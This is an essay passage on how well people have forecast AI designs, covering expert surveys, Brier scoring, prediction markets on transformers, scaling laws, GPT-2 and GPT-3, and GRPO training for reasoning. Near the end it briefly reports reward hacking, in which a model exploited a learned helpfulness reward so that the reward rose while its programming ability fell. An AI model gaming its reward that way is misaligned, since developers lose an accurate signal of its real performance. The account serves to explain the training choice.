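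People also seem to have answered quickly. About 30 respondents ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim", but only two answered "never" when next asked in what year the machine would have a 10% chance of existing. Some of the 30 may have meant that no single method would be enough. Müller and Bostrom included the question partly to get people thinking about what human-level AI would involve before they estimated its date, and wrote that the particular options were "not of much significance".

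Bostrom gathered these opinions partly for his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes five paths to an intellect far above the human level: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological improvement of human brains, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations of people. He thought AI would plausibly get there first but gave emulation some chance. The list is too coarse for forecasting AI designs, because a language model, a logic-based program and an evolved program would all fall under the first path.

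### Doubts about scaling the current paradigm

By 2025, pollsters could ask about an existing paradigm. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society of AI researchers, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked or studied mainly in academia, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. The best-known result concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as systems that match or surpass human cognition. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* reported that 76% of respondents thought adding computing power and data to current models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI.

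The 76% probably describes fewer people than that, because respondents chose which of the AAAI report's themes to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered on reasoning, 36% on *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% on robots and other AI systems with bodies. If the AGI theme drew a share in that range, the 76% comes from between 150 and 260 people who chose to answer on AGI.

The survey's phrase, "scaling up current AI approaches", covers all current approaches, not just language models, and refers to scaling them without new ideas. A researcher who expects a transformer that keeps learning after release could answer "unlikely", and so could one who expects logic-based programs to replace neural networks, though the two expect very different designs. Most respondents expected something to change, but the survey didn't measure what or how much.

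The questions on reasoning came closer to describing a design. AAAI asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques, meaning explicit rules and logic, a system would need for human-level reasoning. Of those who answered, 61.8% put it at half or more, and 24.8% at three quarters or more. The survey also found that 76.9% rated it very important to integrate learning with reasoning methods. The AGI-09 participants had also favoured combinations 16 years earlier, before the current paradigm existed. Both groups may have seen a real limit to any single method, or mixed groups of specialists may tend to favour mixed designs because these leave room for everybody's work.

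The percentage of symbolic techniques in a system also has no agreed unit. If a language model writes a short program and runs it to solve a logic puzzle, the symbolic part might be nearly all of the solution but a tiny fraction of the computation. Two people who agree on exactly how the system works could therefore answer 90% and 10%.

### What can be scored

To score a forecast, someone needs a stated probability and an outcome that can be checked. The usual measure for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score:

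B = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability given to "yes", and o is 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if no. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 1. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Sandberg and Bostrom's form included one question of this kind, which asked for the probability that Watson, an IBM computer, would beat the human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* a month later. The median answer was 64.5%, and Watson won, so the median forecast scores (0.645 − 1)², or about 0.126. The highest forecast, 90%, scores 0.01, and the lowest, 30%, scores 0.49.

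The formula gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. Suppose a forecaster believes Watson has a 64.5% chance. If she reports that figure, her expected score is 0.645 × 0.126 + 0.355 × 0.416, or about 0.23. If she reports 90% to look decisive, she has a 64.5% chance of scoring 0.01 and a 35.5% chance of scoring 0.81, so her expected score worsens to about 0.29.

A single score mostly reflects luck, so forecasters are compared by their averages over many questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* gives an idea of what counts as a large difference. On its benchmark, a language model from October 2024 averaged 0.117 and one from October 2025 averaged 0.102. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, were ahead of the best models by 0.017. Gaps this small are too small to rank forecasters of AI designs on the handful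 of questions resolved so far.

Müller and Bostrom's question about which approaches might contribute most can't be scored even in principle, because there is no outcome to compare the answers with. Today's systems need both neural networks and fast hardware, so asking which contributed more is like asking whether a rectangle owes its area to its length or its width. The word "might" rules out any remaining test, because it can have been true in 2013 that brain emulation might contribute even if it never does. Respondents also gave no probabilities, but that is a smaller problem.

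A usable question would give a date, list mutually exclusive options, and ask for the probability of each. For example, a pollster could ask how likely the system with the best score on a named test on January 1, 2030 is to write out its reasoning as text, reason internally without writing it out, or do neither. This feature matters to safety research, and someone could grade the forecasts in 2030 if the developer disclosed how the system worked.

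### Markets on the transformer's lead

Some questions on forecasting sites meet this standard. Matthew_Barnett's Metaculus question, *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art for language* (2020), opened in July 2020 and closed on December 1, 2025. The median forecast was 85% in October 2024, from 61 people, and 94% in November 2025, from 66. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues still included large transformers in their description of the current paradigm, so the right answer was very probably yes. If so, the October 2024 forecast has a Brier score of 0.0225 and the November 2025 forecast has a score of 0.0036.

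These scores are excellent, but they are not much evidence of insight. Someone who knew nothing about AI and assumed that the leading architecture would still lead a year later would have scored about as well. The forecasts from the summer of 2020, made more than five years ahead, would be a better test.

The remaining 6% in November 2025 is odd, because little time was left for another architecture to take over. Part of it may reflect doubt about how the result would be judged. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* ("SOTA" means state of the art) left less room for that doubt. It would resolve to "no" only if the best language model differed from transformers at least as much as transformers differ from recurrent networks, and a result too close to call would count as "yes". That market stood at 97% in December 2025.

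Metaculus has a similar question for January 1, 2027, with far fewer forecasters. The forecast was 72% from 13 people in October 2024, then rose to 90% from 16 and, by late 2025, to 98% from 19. Some of the rise would have happened without any news, because transformers had less time left to lose their lead. If the risk of losing it had been the same every month, a forecast of 72% in October 2024 should have risen to about 84% by November 2025. The rest of the increase must come from forecasters who changed their minds or from the six who joined. In such a small group, the six newcomers could account for much of it.

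Comparing an early forecast with a late one would be unfair for the same reason. Metaculus partly deals with this by comparing everyone's current forecasts at a fixed "spot scoring time". For the 2027 question, that time was May 17, 2024, three days after the question opened, when the answer was far less certain than it looks now.

Manifold's market on whether the first AGI will be a transformer fell from 51% in an earlier copy to 44% in February 2026, though transformers still led the field. The market may depend more on its rules than on the technology. Under those rules, a layer of linear attention (a variant of attention that needs less compute) counts towards being a transformer, but a state-space layer, which carries a running summary through the text, doesn't. The two are mathematically close, and some layers could be classified as either.

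The 95% median for a first AGI based on deep learning also hides some disagreement, since the mean of the same 267 forecasts was 84.8%. This gap would appear if about one forecaster in eight gave a probability of 10% and everyone else gave 95%. So most forecasters are confident that the first AGI will be based on deep learning, but a minority probably expects something else. Neither of the AGI questions can be scored until someone builds an AGI, and by then the forecasts will be of little use in preparing for it.

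### The Rush–Frankle wager

The best-known bet on an AI architecture is between Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush. Frankle bet that a "Transformer-like model" would still hold the state-of-the-art position in most benchmarked natural language processing tasks on January 1, 2027, and Rush bet against it.

Rush gave his reasons in a podcast interview with Potts (2022). He had become interested in S4, a state-space model that was doing well on some tasks, and he wanted to believe that a researcher in a small laboratory could still come up with something radically new. He had also prepared a talk on what had changed in transformers in their first five years, and concluded that nothing important had. The progress had come from datasets, pretraining and various extensions, and code from 2017 would still look familiar. The bet was on whether that would remain true for another five years.

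By the October 2022 interview, he expected to lose. He said that very large models take years of planning and a lot of money, so developers would be reluctant to risk a major change even if a better architecture existed. He called the wager a bet on the "sociology of science" as much as on language processing. So if Frankle wins, the result will show that transformers kept their lead, but not whether they were the best available design.

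The wager's terms are loose. When Potts asked about diffusion models, which generate an output by removing noise from it step by step, Rush wasn't sure whether one built mostly from transformer blocks would count, and said he would have to discuss it with Frankle. On Manifold's market for the wager, traders asked about mixture-of-experts models, in which only some of several sub-networks process each token. According to one trader, Rush said such a model counts as a transformer if its experts are transformers. Another trader asked about Jamba, a hybrid that combines attention with state-space layers. The proposition has no rule for such cases. It also doesn't list the benchmarks or specify what happens if the leading developers keep their architectures secret.

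This vagueness may not explain why Frankle's side was at 64% on Manifold but 98% on Metaculus. A Manifold trader who was sure that attention would remain important might still have worried that the two men would rule out a leading hybrid. But the Metaculus wording is stricter, so its forecasters should have worried at least as much.

Other Manifold markets also count against this explanation. Matthew_Barnett listed the permitted modifications in detail for Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*, a question on whether that model will use a transformer-like architecture. Despite the clearer definition, the market stood at only 63%, with ten traders. Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* stood at 15%, with six traders, which implies an 85% chance that transformers keep their position. The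 questions differ somewhat, since one concerns a single model and the other whole fields, but with so few traders, either estimate could be one person's opinion.

The market on the wager is larger, with 129 traders, but hardly anyone had traded on it recently. In August 2025, Manifold showed 126 traders and a price of 56%. Over the next eight months, the market gained three traders, and total play money traded rose from about 23,000 to 25,000. Anyone who trusted the Metaculus figure could have bought "yes" at 64 in April 2026 and expected to collect 100 within nine months, a gain of 56%, but few people did. The most likely explanation for most of the gap is that few traders were paying attention, although uncertainty about hybrids may have discouraged some who were.

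One trader sold his "no" position because he now expected researchers to give up looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead.

The two crowds' Brier scores will differ widely once the questions resolve. If both resolve to "yes", the 98% forecast will score 0.0004 and the 64% forecast about 0.13. If both resolve to "no", they will score about 0.96 and 0.41. The 98% forecast has the better (lower) expected score only if the true chance is above 81%, the midpoint between the two. However, a hybrid at the top of the benchmarks could count as "Transformer-like" for the wager but not as a "transformer model" for Metaculus, in which case the crowds would have been forecasting different things.

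### Forecasts without probabilities

Some forecasters make definite predictions, without probabilities, and grade them later. *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, has done this since 2018. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) reports 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 predictions graded by 2026, which covered all aspects of AI. The 48% hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how likely each prediction seemed when it was made.

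Several of the predictions about methods did well. In 2020, the review predicted that attention-based networks would move from language into computer vision and achieve the best results there. A year later, vision transformers led ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. In 2021, the review predicted that transformers would replace recurrent networks in the world models that game-playing agents use to learn, and that these agents would surpass people in large, rich games. It graded this a hit because two systems had made "progress in this direction", although the prediction required much more than that.

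Another hit from the same year is even more doubtful. The prediction was that small hybrids of transformers and convolutional networks (an older design for images) would match the best ImageNet accuracy, 90.88%, with a tenth of the parameters. The system offered as proof reached 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters, so it missed both targets, although the predicted direction of progress was correct.

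The broadest of these predictions, from 2018, was that deep learning would continue to dominate without major alternatives. The graders gave it a partial hit and commented, "Yes, but not entirely clear how to evaluate this." It is easier to check one of the predictions for 2027, that an AI agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without a model upgrade. The agent might do this through continual learning or by keeping better notes while its parameters stay frozen, so even a clear hit would not reveal the training method.

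## Pretrained language models and who expected them

Between 2018 and 2020, pretraining on text went from a useful technique in language research to the basis of the current paradigm. In December 2016, several leading laboratories were still betting on agents trained by reinforcement learning in games and simulations. A few forecasters at the time expected parts of what followed and wrote down their reasons.

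### Agents in games and simulations

Deep learning's first big successes came from supervised learning, in which people label examples and a network learns to reproduce the labels. But labels are expensive, and a network that has learned to name the objects in photographs can't do much else. Reinforcement learning seemed to avoid both problems, since an agent generates its own training data by acting, and any game with a score supplies a reward. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind that had learned partly by playing against itself, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players.

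On 5 December 2016, OpenAI released Universe, a platform for training agents on a far wider range of tasks. *Universe* (2016) describes a thousand environments, including Flash games, web browser tasks and the driving game GTA V. The agent saw the screen's pixels and used a virtual keyboard and mouse, so in principle it could attempt anything a person does at a computer. OpenAI hoped the platform would help general agents as ImageNet had helped image recognition, where error rates fell from 28% in 2010 to 3% in 2016. On the same day Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI, argued in *OpenAI reveals its Universe, DeepMind figures out catastrophic forgetting* (2016) that the strategic contest in AI had moved from static datasets to environments and computation. He noted that Facebook and DeepMind were preparing StarCraft for AI research, and that Microsoft had done the same with Minecraft.

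OpenAI thought Universe might lead to general ability because experience of many different tasks would give a single agent knowledge and strategies it could reuse on a new one. Agents of the time began every task knowing nothing and made random movements through tens of millions of trials. AlphaGo could beat anyone at Go, but nobody could explain the rules of another board game to it and then play that game against it. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, told MIT Technology Review that Universe's most important product would be general-purpose algorithms.

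The early results were mixed. One agent learned a very fast version of Pong in an hour and scored +17 out of 21, while people scored −11. On some browser tasks, trial and error rarely found a rewarded action, so OpenAI trained the agents to copy recordings of people. In a 2016 post about games, it recommended such copying as a practical way to give an agent sensible behaviour before switching to reinforcement learning. Developers now train language models in that order.

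In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the independent writer Gwern Branwen describes DeepMind's plan, from the outside, as reproducing the abilities of a mammal's brain one module at a time. Each module would be large and expensive, but researchers would first have to find the right algorithm for it. A comparison in the same essay shows that a shortage of computing power didn't force this choice. OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for the board game Go, used 1,860 petaflop/s-days of computation. (One petaflop/s-day is the computation a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second.) That is about half the 3,640 used by GPT-3, the language model that convinced many people in 2020.

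### LeCun's cake

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, disagreed with the emphasis on reinforcement learning. He compared intelligence to a cake. Most of the cake was unsupervised learning, which finds structure in data without labels or rewards, while the icing was supervised learning and the cherry was reinforcement learning. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) dates the comparison to the NIPS conference in December 2016, but LeCun had already used it that March, during AlphaGo's match against Lee. Information Age's *DeepMind’s AlphaGo victory not true AI, says Facebook’s AI chief* quotes him as saying that researchers knew how to make the icing and the cherry, but not the cake.

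LeCun (2017), in *A Path to AI*, justified the comparison by arguing that a large network needs fewer examples when it has to predict more information from each one. A reward occasionally supplies a few bits, a human label supplies 10 to 10,000 bits, and predicting the next frames of a video supplies millions. He quoted Geoffrey Hinton's calculation that the brain has about 10¹⁴ connections and a person lives for about 10⁹ seconds, so learning has to set about 10⁵ connections per second, and only the senses deliver that much information.

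The argument had the right proportions for the language models of the next few years, which got most of their training from prediction, some from labelled examples and a little from rewards. But LeCun expected the wrong kind of data. Most of his slides on prediction concern video, and he called generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones, "extremely promising". He mentions text only in passing, as one of several places where a machine might fill in blanks, although a talk abstract in Robohub's *Yann LeCun* (2016) mentions learning from "video or text".

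Text looks like a poor choice of training data by LeCun's own measure, bits per prediction. A model such as GPT-2 picks each next token from about 50,000 possibilities, which is worth at most log₂(50,000), or 15.6 bits, near the bottom of the range he gave for labels. Anyone who ranked sources of data by this measure would have chosen video, though LeCun warned that the bits in video were unreliable and admitted that video prediction was far from solved. His measure does not account for the fact that people write text to convey facts and arguments, so a few bits of it can carry a good deal of what a model needs to learn.

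### From transfer to GPT-2

The first results that favoured text were about transfer, which means using training on one task to improve performance on another. In April 2017, OpenAI researchers trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. After training, one unit tracked whether a review was favourable, though the network had not been given any ratings. In January 2018, Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder pretrained a model on Wikipedia and fine-tuned it to classify texts. With 100 labelled examples, it did as well as a model trained from scratch on 100 times as many.

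OpenAI's first GPT followed in June 2018. It was a transformer with 117 million parameters, pretrained on books and fine-tuned separately for each task. It beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 language tests. That autumn, Google trained BERT to fill in missing words, and it set records on 11 language tests. Both models needed labelled examples for each new task, so a cautious observer could see pretraining as just a better way to start supervised learning.

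OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) reports training GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. OpenAI then tested GPT-2 on datasets it had not been trained on, and compared it with systems that had often been trained specifically for those tests.

| Test | GPT-2 | Previous record | People |
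|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas: decide what a pronoun refers to | 70.70% | 63.7% | over 92% |
| LAMBADA: guess the last word of a passage | 63.24% | 59.23% | over 95% |
| Children's Book Test: restore a missing common noun | 93.30% | 85.7% | 96% |

On LAMBADA, GPT-2 also lowered perplexity from 99 to 8.6. A perplexity of 99 means that a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 99 equally likely words, so GPT-2 reduced the equivalent choice to about 9 words.

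All of these tests are close to the model's training task. Answering questions, summarising and translating are less similar to it, but GPT-2 did them when researchers arranged the prompt so that the answer was the natural continuation. This works because web pages contain demonstrations of many tasks, such as a French sentence beside its English translation. GPT-2 was still well behind specialised systems. Its technical paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), reports a score of 55 out of 100 on a conversational question-answering test, without using that test's training examples. Scores rose steadily as the researchers increased the model's size.

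OpenAI also predicted that performance on such tasks should increase further with more computing power and data, because the tasks are part of general language modelling. Alec Radford, Dario Amodei, Clark and Sutskever signed the post. All four had worked on Universe, so some of the people who built the new paradigm had backed a different one 26 months earlier.

### The scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, turned that expectation into equations in January 2020. They measured loss, the average penalty a model pays for giving too little probability to the word that came next. Loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the amount of computation, and some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The width and depth of the network hardly mattered within a wide range. In its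 general form, such a law is

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

Here C is the computation, L∞ is a floor that the loss cannot go below however much computation is used, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. If they subtract the floor from the loss and plot the result against C on logarithmic scales, the points fall on a straight line with slope −α. They can then fit the line to small models and extend it to predict the loss of a larger model before training it.

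Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed amount of computation, C, between model size and training data. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they found that the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27. With ten times the computation, a developer would therefore make the model 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much text. This encouraged developers to build very large models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that those models had been trained on too little data for their size, so the recommended split was wrong even though the loss did follow a smooth curve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the slope of such curves differs between experimental settings, and treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

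### GPT-3

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020. The model's design was broadly similar to GPT-2's, but it had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many. A user could write a few worked examples in the prompt, such as scrambled words beside their solutions, and GPT-3 would solve the next one. Its parameters didn't change while it did so, and nobody had trained it to learn from examples in this way. The same method worked to varying degrees for arithmetic, translation and analogy questions from American college entrance tests.

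GPT-3's loss followed the expected curve. Gwern gives OpenAI's fitted formula as L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048), where C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. For GPT-3, C = 3,640, which gives a loss of about 1.73. GPT-2's loss in the same units is about 2.3, so GPT-3 reduced it by about a quarter. Gwern concludes that GPT-3 halved the loss because he uses a figure of 3.3 for GPT-2, which he calculated with base-2 logarithms, while the formula uses natural ones. The smaller improvement in prediction makes the new abilities more surprising.

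In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written in May 2022, Gwern recalls that most researchers in 2020 were disappointed by the moderate gains from a model more than 100 times larger. Opinions changed after people had used it for some months. He writes that researchers were by then hurrying to explain that they had predicted it all along, which is a good reason to trust only dated forecasts.

### Forecasts made after GPT-3

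Gwern's essay *The scaling hypothesis* is dated 28 May 2020, the day the GPT-3 paper came out, and he was still adding to it in October, so it was not a prediction of GPT-3, though it is sometimes treated as one. He says he was surprised. He had read the scaling papers but still thought that the curves had begun to bend and that models much above 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify.

Gwern did expect models to keep improving well beyond GPT-3's size. He found the strong scaling hypothesis increasingly plausible. It holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, training larger networks on more varied data will produce more sophisticated behaviour, without a new algorithm for each ability. His forecasts about companies were less accurate. In 2020 he thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach, let alone start an arms race, but by 2022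 he was listing rival models from Google, DeepMind and Facebook. That year he also predicted that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use powerful models directly. He later called this his most important wrong prediction, because ChatGPT's success panicked them into doing so.

LeCun had become a critic of learning from text. In 2022 he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because he believed that no text in the world explained this. His reasoning had hardly changed since 2016, when he already thought that machines had to acquire common sense by observing the world. GPT-4, released little more than a year after his 2022 claim, in March 2023, answered the question about the table correctly. But GPT-4 could take images as input, so it may not have learned this from text alone, and one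 correct answer is weak evidence of physical understanding in general.

Another sceptical forecast is harder to grade. *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* predicted that larger models would be useful but not "smart" in any way that GPT-3 wasn't, and would remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning. Later models reason far better than GPT-3, but developers also added reinforcement learning for reasoning, so the improvement doesn't show what size alone would have achieved.

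### Why most forecasters missed it

One explanation is that the evidence didn't exist. This is largely right for the expert polls of 2009 to 2013 and for most of what people wrote in 2016. The transformer appeared in 2017, and before then nobody had shown that a model trained only to predict text could do a range of other tasks. Gwern lists several doubts that were reasonable at the time, including that the method might need more text than exists, or that networks might go on absorbing facts and style without ever learning to reason. No experiment available in 2016 could have ruled these out.

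The explanation works less well from December 2017, two and a half years before GPT-3. That month, researchers at the Chinese company Baidu published power-law learning curves for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness et al., 2017). According to *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), others had found such curves in single fields from 2015 onwards, but nobody had yet quantified the effect of model size in a way that allowed predictions. Few forecasters used the part of the evidence that had been published.

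But the scaling curves wouldn't necessarily have led anyone to expect GPT-3. At face value they look discouraging, because under the formula for GPT-3, doubling the computation lowers the loss by only 3.3%, and halving the loss takes 1.9 million times as much computation. Readers also couldn't tell from a given loss what a model would be able to do. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, which projected GPT-3's results to larger models, points out that scaling laws for next-word prediction don't directly give scores on other tasks.

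Gwern's account of how a model learns shows why the conversion is hard. An untrained model needs 8 bits to predict each character. Learning how common each letter is lowers this to about 5 bits, learning words lowers it to 3 or 4, and at about 2 bits the model's sentences begin to make sense. After that, important abilities lower the number only slightly. His example is a 73-character sentence about Janelle, who ate some ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that guesses between "he" and "she" at random needs one extra bit, which is only 0.014 bits per character, although any reader would notice the mistake. People reach about 0.7 bits per character, and he argues that a model gains most of what we call reasoning over the last few tenths of a bit above that level.

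In OpenAI's tests, the full GPT-3 model added two-digit numbers correctly almost every time when it had examples in the prompt, while the next largest version, with 13 billion parameters, was right only about half the time. The loss curve between the two models was smooth. Gwern said he knew of no one who had predicted quantitatively that these abilities would appear where they did.

Forecasters also tended to back one method when the answer was a combination. By June 2018, researchers had the transformer, next-word prediction, plenty of web text and a way to adapt a pretrained model to other tasks. OpenAI had correctly said in 2016 that agents failed because they lacked knowledge they could carry from task to task, but it looked for that knowledge in more games and later found it in text. LeCun was right about prediction but looked for it in video.

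Forecasting "a combination" would have been too vague, though, because that answer, like the "integrative designs" favoured in the AGI-09 poll, fits almost anything. *Deep Learning*, a 2015 conference tutorial by Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, listed four ingredients for progress towards AI: a lot of data, very flexible models, enough computing power, and strong built-in assumptions about the structure of the world. GPT-3 roughly fits this list, but so would a giant network trained on video. Any reasonable forecaster in 2016 would have given GPT-3's particular combination a small probability.

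None of these explanations accounts for what happened after GPT-3 was public. By 26 October 2020, about five months after the paper, Gwern could find no new dense model (one that uses all its parameters on every token) larger than Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters. Researchers had read the evidence by then, and he blames a lack of conviction at the other laboratories. Some of the delay may also have been ordinary preparation, since large training runs take months to plan and pay for. In either case, forecasting the next design requires guessing what a few organisations will be willing to fund, which can't be inferred from loss curves.

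### Forecasters who gave the right reasons

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, argued in 1998 that AI had stalled for 30 years because researchers lacked computing power, and that progress would speed up as computing power became cheap. He expected affordable machines to rival the human brain in the 2020s. Gwern counts him among the few early believers in large neural networks, with Sutskever, Amodei, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Shane Legg. Moravec was right that computing power was the resource that mattered, and roughly right about when it would arrive. As Gwern reports it, Moravec made a forecast about hardware and didn't predict what the machines would learn from. Sutskever and Amodei also believed in scale, and in 2016 they were helping to train agents on Flash games.

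On 19 November 2016, Christiano estimated a more than 10% chance of AGI without new ideas about intelligence. His reason was that learning algorithms with a lot of computation and data had done surprisingly well over the previous 30 years, compared with approaches that require understanding how to think. That reason has held up well, and Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* made the same point famous in 2019. But Christiano thought such a system would most likely be trained by reinforcement learning, which was close to the method OpenAI announced 16 days later. His estimate can't be scored yet because it concerns AGI, not language models.

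To support the estimate, he guessed that a forecaster in 1990, if forced to describe a concrete way that AGI might work, could easily have put 10–20% on the same cluster of designs. If asked what AGI without new ideas would look like, the forecaster could have put 20–40% on it. Nobody made this forecast, so these figures aren't evidence that anyone in 1990 expected such designs, but they do suggest that a broad class of designs can be a reasonable bet decades ahead. The cluster included game-playing agents as well as language models, so even a forecaster who gave it 20% would have had to give pretraining on text a lower probability.

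LeCun's 2016 forecast was more specific. He based it mainly on the correct claim that labels and rewards alone carry too little information to train a very large network. He deserves credit for saying so in the week of AlphaGo's victory, when the opposite view was most attractive. The forecast also reflected his preference for rich sensory data, which later led him to underestimate text.

OpenAI has the best record on the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Its researchers wrote in February 2019 that more computation and data would improve performance, quantified the effect on loss in January 2020, and in May published GPT-3, which fit that relationship. They forecast at most 15 months ahead and didn't specify which abilities would appear. They were also building the system themselves, so they were partly predicting their own decisions.

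## Reinforcement learning for reasoning and who expected it

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Four months later DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a comparable model called R1 and published its method. Pretraining on text had replaced game-playing agents as the main route to general ability, and now reinforcement learning returned as a second stage after pretraining. Several people had predicted parts of this change, but they rarely said when it would happen or how much difference it would make.

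### The training loop

OpenAI published few details of how it trained o1, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1's training step by step. Training starts with a pretrained model and questions whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics or programming tasks with tests. The model writes several solutions to each question, each with a chain of thought and a final answer. The solutions differ because the model picks each token at random, according to its computed probabilities. A checking program then gives each solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, regardless of the reasoning. DeepSeek added a separate reward for putting the reasoning between the required markers.

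The next step compares each solution with the others for the same question. DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), computes an "advantage" for each one:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Here r_i is the reward of solution i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the solutions to that question. Suppose the question asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 20, and the model writes four solutions.

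| Solution | Final answer | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes ten pairs that each add up to 21 | 210 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| Makes ten pairs but takes each to be 20 | 200 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Adds the numbers one by one and leaves out 20 | 190 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Multiplies 20 by 21 and forgets to halve | 420 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The update adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of the first solution more likely and the tokens of the other three less likely. The model is then more likely to pair the numbers correctly on a similar sum. If three of the four solutions had been right, each would have had an advantage of only +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so a solution with the rarer result always gets more weight. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, every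 reward would have equalled the average and the question would have contributed nothing to the update.

GRPO limits how fast the model changes in two ways. It gives no further credit for raising a token's probability once that probability has grown by a set factor, and it subtracts a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could still change a lot over the whole run.

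All the tokens in a solution share its advantage. If a solution contains a false step but reaches the right answer by luck, the update makes the false step more likely too. This should matter less over many solutions, because sound steps lead to right answers more often than false ones. DeepSeek's first version, R1-Zero, wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions at every training step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million solutions in total.

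### Why the loop starts from a pretrained model

If a model never gets an answer right, all its rewards are zero and there is nothing to reinforce. This would happen to a network with random parameters. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of writing any particular 20-token answer is about one in 10⁹⁴. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* gives this scarcity of rewards as a reason why reinforcement learning for language models always starts from a pretrained one. Rewards are easier to get in board games, which have a limited number of legal moves and usually end with a winner. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned them from self-play, without human games to imitate.

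DeepSeek's pretrained model already solved 15.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. If it solves a given problem 15.6% of the time, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.156)¹⁶, or about 93%. If it succeeded only once in a million attempts, that chance would be 0.0016%, and nearly all the computation would be wasted.

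A stronger starting model also seems to perform better after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained a smaller, 32-billion-parameter model in the same way for more than 10,000 steps, and it reached 47.0% on the AIME, against 77.9% for R1-Zero. When DeepSeek instead fine-tuned the small model on solutions that R1 had written, it reached 72.6%, so the small model could reason much better than it had learned to by trial and error.

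### Precursors in 2022 and 2023

Researchers had published most of the components by 2023. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that large language models solve many more multi-step problems when the prompt includes worked examples that show the intermediate steps. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that year that adding "Let's think step by step" also helped. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the later journal version of DeepSeek's paper, credits this work but points out that relying on human examples is limiting, because people have to write them and a model that copies human reasoning has no way to find a better kind.

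Also in 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues published STaR, the "Self-Taught Reasoner", which needed only a few written examples of reasoning. Their model wrote a chain of thought for each question. They kept the chains that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the model on them and repeated the process. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the right answer and had it write reasoning that led there. STaR's loop is close to the one DeepSeek used, but STaR learned only from successful solutions, while GRPO also makes unsuccessful ones less likely.

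*Let's Verify Step by Step*, published by OpenAI researchers in May 2023, addressed the problem of false steps. The researchers collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in mathematical solutions and trained a second model to predict those judgements. This model was better at choosing the best of many solutions than a model trained to judge only final answers.

A forecaster who extrapolated from that result would have expected the next generation of models to learn from step-by-step marking. DeepSeek instead trained R1 to reason with a simpler method that it could scale up, which checks only the final answer by fixed rules. It avoided trained reward models for reasoning, whether they judged steps or outcomes, because a model can learn to exploit their mistakes during a long training run. DeepSeek saw this happen with a reward model for helpfulness, where the reward kept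 rising while the model got worse at programming contests.

### What o1 and R1 gained

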